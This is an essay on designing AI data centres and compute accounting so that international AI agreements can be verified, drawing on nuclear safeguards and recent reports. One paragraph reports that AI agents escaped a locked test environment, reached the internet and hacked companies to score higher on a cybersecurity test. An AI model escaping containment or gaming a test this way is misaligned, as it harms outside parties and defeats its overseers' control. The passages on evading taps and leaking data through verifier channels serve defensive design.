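O'Gara and colleagues recommend developing tools now and letting governments decide later whether to use them. This resembles leaving a spare cable duct in a reactor, although an owner has more reason to worry about an unused lock on a chip than about an empty duct. Ansari adds that the opportunity may not last, because it depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. If other manufacturers supplied a tenth of new computing power without the mechanism, the covered share would level off at about 90%, and a government that wanted to cheat could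 buy from those manufacturers.

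## Data centres designed for inspection and protection

Chips in a data centre receive their work and return their results over cables. Inspectors could learn much about this work by monitoring the data sent over these cables, even if they trusted none of the chips. The IAEA similarly monitors the tanks at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

### The Oxford scheme

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University, asked which AI agreements states could check. They made pessimistic assumptions: developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies. These are some of their ratings:

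| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | yes | yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | no | maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | no | yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | very limited | limited |

Data centres could be designed the same way as nuclear facilities, but this would require a lot of construction. Owners would install verification hardware with one narrow purpose, which would make it much easier to check than an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. Rival states would also set up a *mutually verified data centre*, whose equipment and software each side had examined. It could rerun a sample of the work done elsewhere and report whether the results matched, without revealing the model or the data.

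The joint facility could be fairly small. It would need about 1,000 chips to rerun 0.1% of the work of ten sites with 100,000 chips each. It would probably need some chips of every type the sites use, because different types round numbers slightly differently, and an honest rerun on another type might not match the original results.

### A design for chips already in use

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that doesn't require new chips or the joint facility. The system is meant to be installed in weeks or months, using parts already on sale.

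Network taps would copy the traffic on the fibre cables that connect the AI servers. Each tap would turn the data into *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data but don't reveal what it contains. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the owner would keep the data. Later the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the owner would have to load the matching data into on-site computers with no outside connection. These computers would check the data against the hashes, examine or rerun the work, and release an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the owner had used a permitted model.

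Each side could supply its own simple processors for the same job, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Different results from the two sets of processors would reveal a fault or a trick.

Random sampling works well here. If a fraction *f* of the records shows forbidden work and inspectors check *n* of them, their chance of finding at least one is:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are forbidden, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the site has produced a million records or a billion. At a reprocessing plant such as Rokkasho, by contrast, measurement error grows with the size of the plant. Sampling, however, covers only work that passed through a network tap. An owner who ran a cable around the taps, or hid servers behind a wall, would leave no record of that work, so the whole design depends on inspectors knowing what is in the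 building.

Engineers have started testing parts of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network taps and reruns work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing racks of H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who control the test plan and publish failures as well as successes. Lucid's results should be more informative, because Amodo sells hardware engineering and has an interest in reporting good results. Both pilots are much smaller than a real AI data centre.

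### What to plan into the building

The table compares what each scheme would need. The entries on space and cabling are inferences from how the equipment would work.

| | Oxford scheme | Retrofit design |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes place | In a separate, jointly verified facility | In an isolated room on the site |
| Space | Room beside the servers for recording hardware, plus the joint facility | Room for taps, data storage and the isolated computers |
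| Cabling | Few links out of each group of servers, all visible | The same, with enough slack to insert taps |
| Access | Inspectors at both the monitored site and the joint facility | Random inspections of taps and sensors |
| Guarding | Both sides watch the joint facility | Constant watch on entrances, tap cabling and the perimeter |

The amount of traffic the owner must store, or be able to reproduce exactly, depends heavily on where the taps are placed. A single 400-gigabit link in full use carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, and a large site has many thousands of links. The text going in and out of the models takes up far less space, about 40 terabytes a day even for 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) at about 4 bytes each. Grouping the servers into blocks with few outgoing links would therefore save the owner a lot of equipment, although inspectors would still need to check what happened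 inside each block.

*A system overview* sets a target for the retrofit of less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For $20 billion of hardware, 1% is $200 million. The IAEA's best-case figure for a reactor is 0.1% of the capital cost, and reactor vendors are reluctant to plan for even that much.

### Keeping thieves and saboteurs out

Thieves would mostly want a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A thief would copy the weights and leave the owner with the original, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

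RAND, an American research institute, published five security levels for model weights in 2024, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. It recommended, among other things, physically limiting how fast data can leave a site. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link and three months over a 1-megabit link. A site that only trains models might manage with the slow link, but one that serves the public could not. If a public site sent out 10 million tokens a second, a thief who secretly used 1% of that capacity could remove the terabyte in about a month. Designers can keep unreleased models in a separate building with a slow link, but the weights of a model on sale have to be where customers' requests arrive.

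The retrofit design assumes an even stronger adversary than most reactor owners face, a government with the world's best hackers and the cooperation of all its domestic companies. The draft calls its description of the threat under-developed, but it does specify that guards should record everyone who enters and every device a visitor touches. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, which could carry data without a cable. A company can't be expected to do all this alone against a hostile state, so the nuclear practice of dividing responsibility between operator and government would be useful.

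Saboteurs may not need to enter the computer hall, because transformers and cooling equipment often stand outdoors and AI chips have to shut down quickly without cooling. As at a reactor, the remedy is to keep duplicate equipment far apart. Sabotaging a data centre would have very different consequences, though, because the public would not receive a radiation dose. Protection against sabotage is worth most at sites that a government or a hospital depends on.

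AI developers must also guard against the models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A test network with no physical connection to the outside would have made this much harder. Removing the connection later is awkward because staff by then rely on it for tasks such as software updates and storage.

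A data centre's location is even harder to change. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, so that inspectors don't have to pass a military laboratory to reach the servers. Owners would also struggle to add radio shielding, a wider gap between building and fence, or separate routes for power and cooling after construction, though they can improve cameras, software and guards at any time.

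### Inspectors and monitoring lines as leaks

Every inspector and network tap in a data centre is another route by which information could be stolen. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and consider it the central political obstacle to some agreements. The retrofit design treats the verifier as a possible thief from the start. The verifier's hardware might smuggle data out over the fibre link that carries the hashes, or the verifier's government might recruit an inspector to steal data. The draft therefore proposes mixed teams of inspectors who watch one another, and sensors that can send the verifier only an alarm.

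A fixed format for the answers protects the weights very well. If the verifier received 1,000 yes-or-no answers a day, compromised equipment could leak at most 1,000 bits a day, and a terabyte of weights would take about 22 million years to send. A one-page description of a training trick, roughly 16,000 bits, would take 16 days. But the equipment would have to falsify answers to send it, and the owner would investigate the resulting failures, so stealing the trick this way would be difficult. An inspector could much more easily memorise it. Inspections therefore put a company's methods at greater risk than its models, and the methods may be what a rival wants most.

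*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much companies worry that outside scrutiny will help their competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal, but readers still have to take its judgement on trust. This is tolerable when the assessor is a respected non-profit in the same country, but a rival government would want to see more evidence, and the company would be less willing to share it.

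False alarms could also destroy an agreement. If machines checked a million pieces of work a day and wrongly rejected one in a million, inspectors would face about one unexplained failure a day. The draft proposes that both sides test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on how much the owner must reveal at each stage of an investigation, so that a cheating owner cannot blame every failure on a faulty cable.

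### Counting chips and accounting for computation

Inspectors can count chips as individual items, but computation is more like the liquids in a reprocessing plant, which have to be measured in bulk. Inspectors could draw up a balance by taking the total computation the chips could have done and subtracting the recorded work and the capacity left idle. Any remainder would be computation unaccounted for.

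A site with 100,000 H100s, each running at the rate used earlier of 400 trillion operations a second, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If inspectors could account for the chips' time only to within 5%, they could miss about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European Union's threshold for extra oversight of a model. To get below the threshold, they would need to be accurate to within about 3%. That sounds achievable, but larger sites would require greater accuracy, as they do for plutonium.

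### A threshold that shrinks

A fixed limit on training computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve, and estimates of how quickly they improve differ widely. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of three times a year by Ho and colleagues, and puts the recent figure at 16 to 60 times a year. MIRI looked at the model that used the least training computation to reach each level, which is the relevant comparison for a cheat trying to catch up. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The table shows how many H100s would be enough to reach the same capability later.

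| Yearly fall in computation needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 11,000 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 5,400 | 900 |
| 16-fold (MIRI, low) | 2,000 | 130 |
| 60-fold (MIRI, high) | 540 | 9 |

The last figure is hard to believe as a forecast, but even at Epoch AI's rate a fixed limit would be badly out of date after two years. Better data is part of the reason. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold, and better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. Data, like algorithms, can be copied to a hidden site.

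The reply is that researchers need computation to find better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending partly on spending on computation, although their model rules out runaway progress driven by software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so someone with a small hidden cluster would benefit less from them.

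*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress depends on research labour to the power 0.55 and research computation to the power 0.45. In this model, if labour stayed the same, halving a laboratory's research computation would slow its progress by about 27%, and halving its progress would take a cut of nearly 80%. Limits on computation would therefore still slow progress, but they would have to be severe, and they should apply to a company's total research computing rather than to each training run.

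This makes the building more important. A verifier would need to know how an owner divides its chips between research and serving customers. One claim Amodo hopes to make provable is that a set of chips runs only finished models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already proposes publishing how a company allocates its computation.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, assesses the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A joint facility could measure the loss on an agreed text and reveal a single number. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a company could stay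 within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

### Finding a hidden data centre

The largest AI data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a city. Harack and colleagues expect governments to track one another's investments in chips and power without any cooperation. Small sites are harder to find. If 900 chips were enough, they would need little more than a megawatt, which many factories use, so satellite pictures would not help. Harack and colleagues assume that training can be spread over small sites, so they want verification to cover those too. Governments would have to keep track of chips from the factory onwards, which is easier for new chips than for the millions already sold.

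### An agreement to verify

States have made no commitment on AI comparable to the treaty commitments that the IAEA verifies. The closest nuclear precedent may be arms control between rivals, because the United States and China would both have to accept inspection, whereas the NPT exempts the nuclear-weapon states from this requirement. Harack and colleagues point out that better verification methods helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible, so verification tools can be developed before an agreement.

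In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). This agreement is also close to the kind that Harack and colleagues think is hardest to verify.

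*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It warns that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also says that companies and countries may need to gain time but face strong pressure not to slow down alone. The statement doesn't call for a slowdown now or specify what the tools should be. The signatories include Kaplan, Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They signed as individuals, but OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the statement as companies, according to Notebookcheck.

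Washington's response has been modest, and the government does not appear to have announced a programme to build the tools that the employees asked for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building such tools, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and a Democratic congressman, Josh Gottheimer, endorsed the employees' request in August (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main steps as internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The same day, the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating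 them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. In a second essay on pacing, Amodei also wants legislation to provide for such evaluators and set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Embedded evaluators could start work without any new hardware. But Chinese officials would have little reason to believe evaluators invited in by an American company, and American officials would have as little reason to believe evaluators in Beijing.
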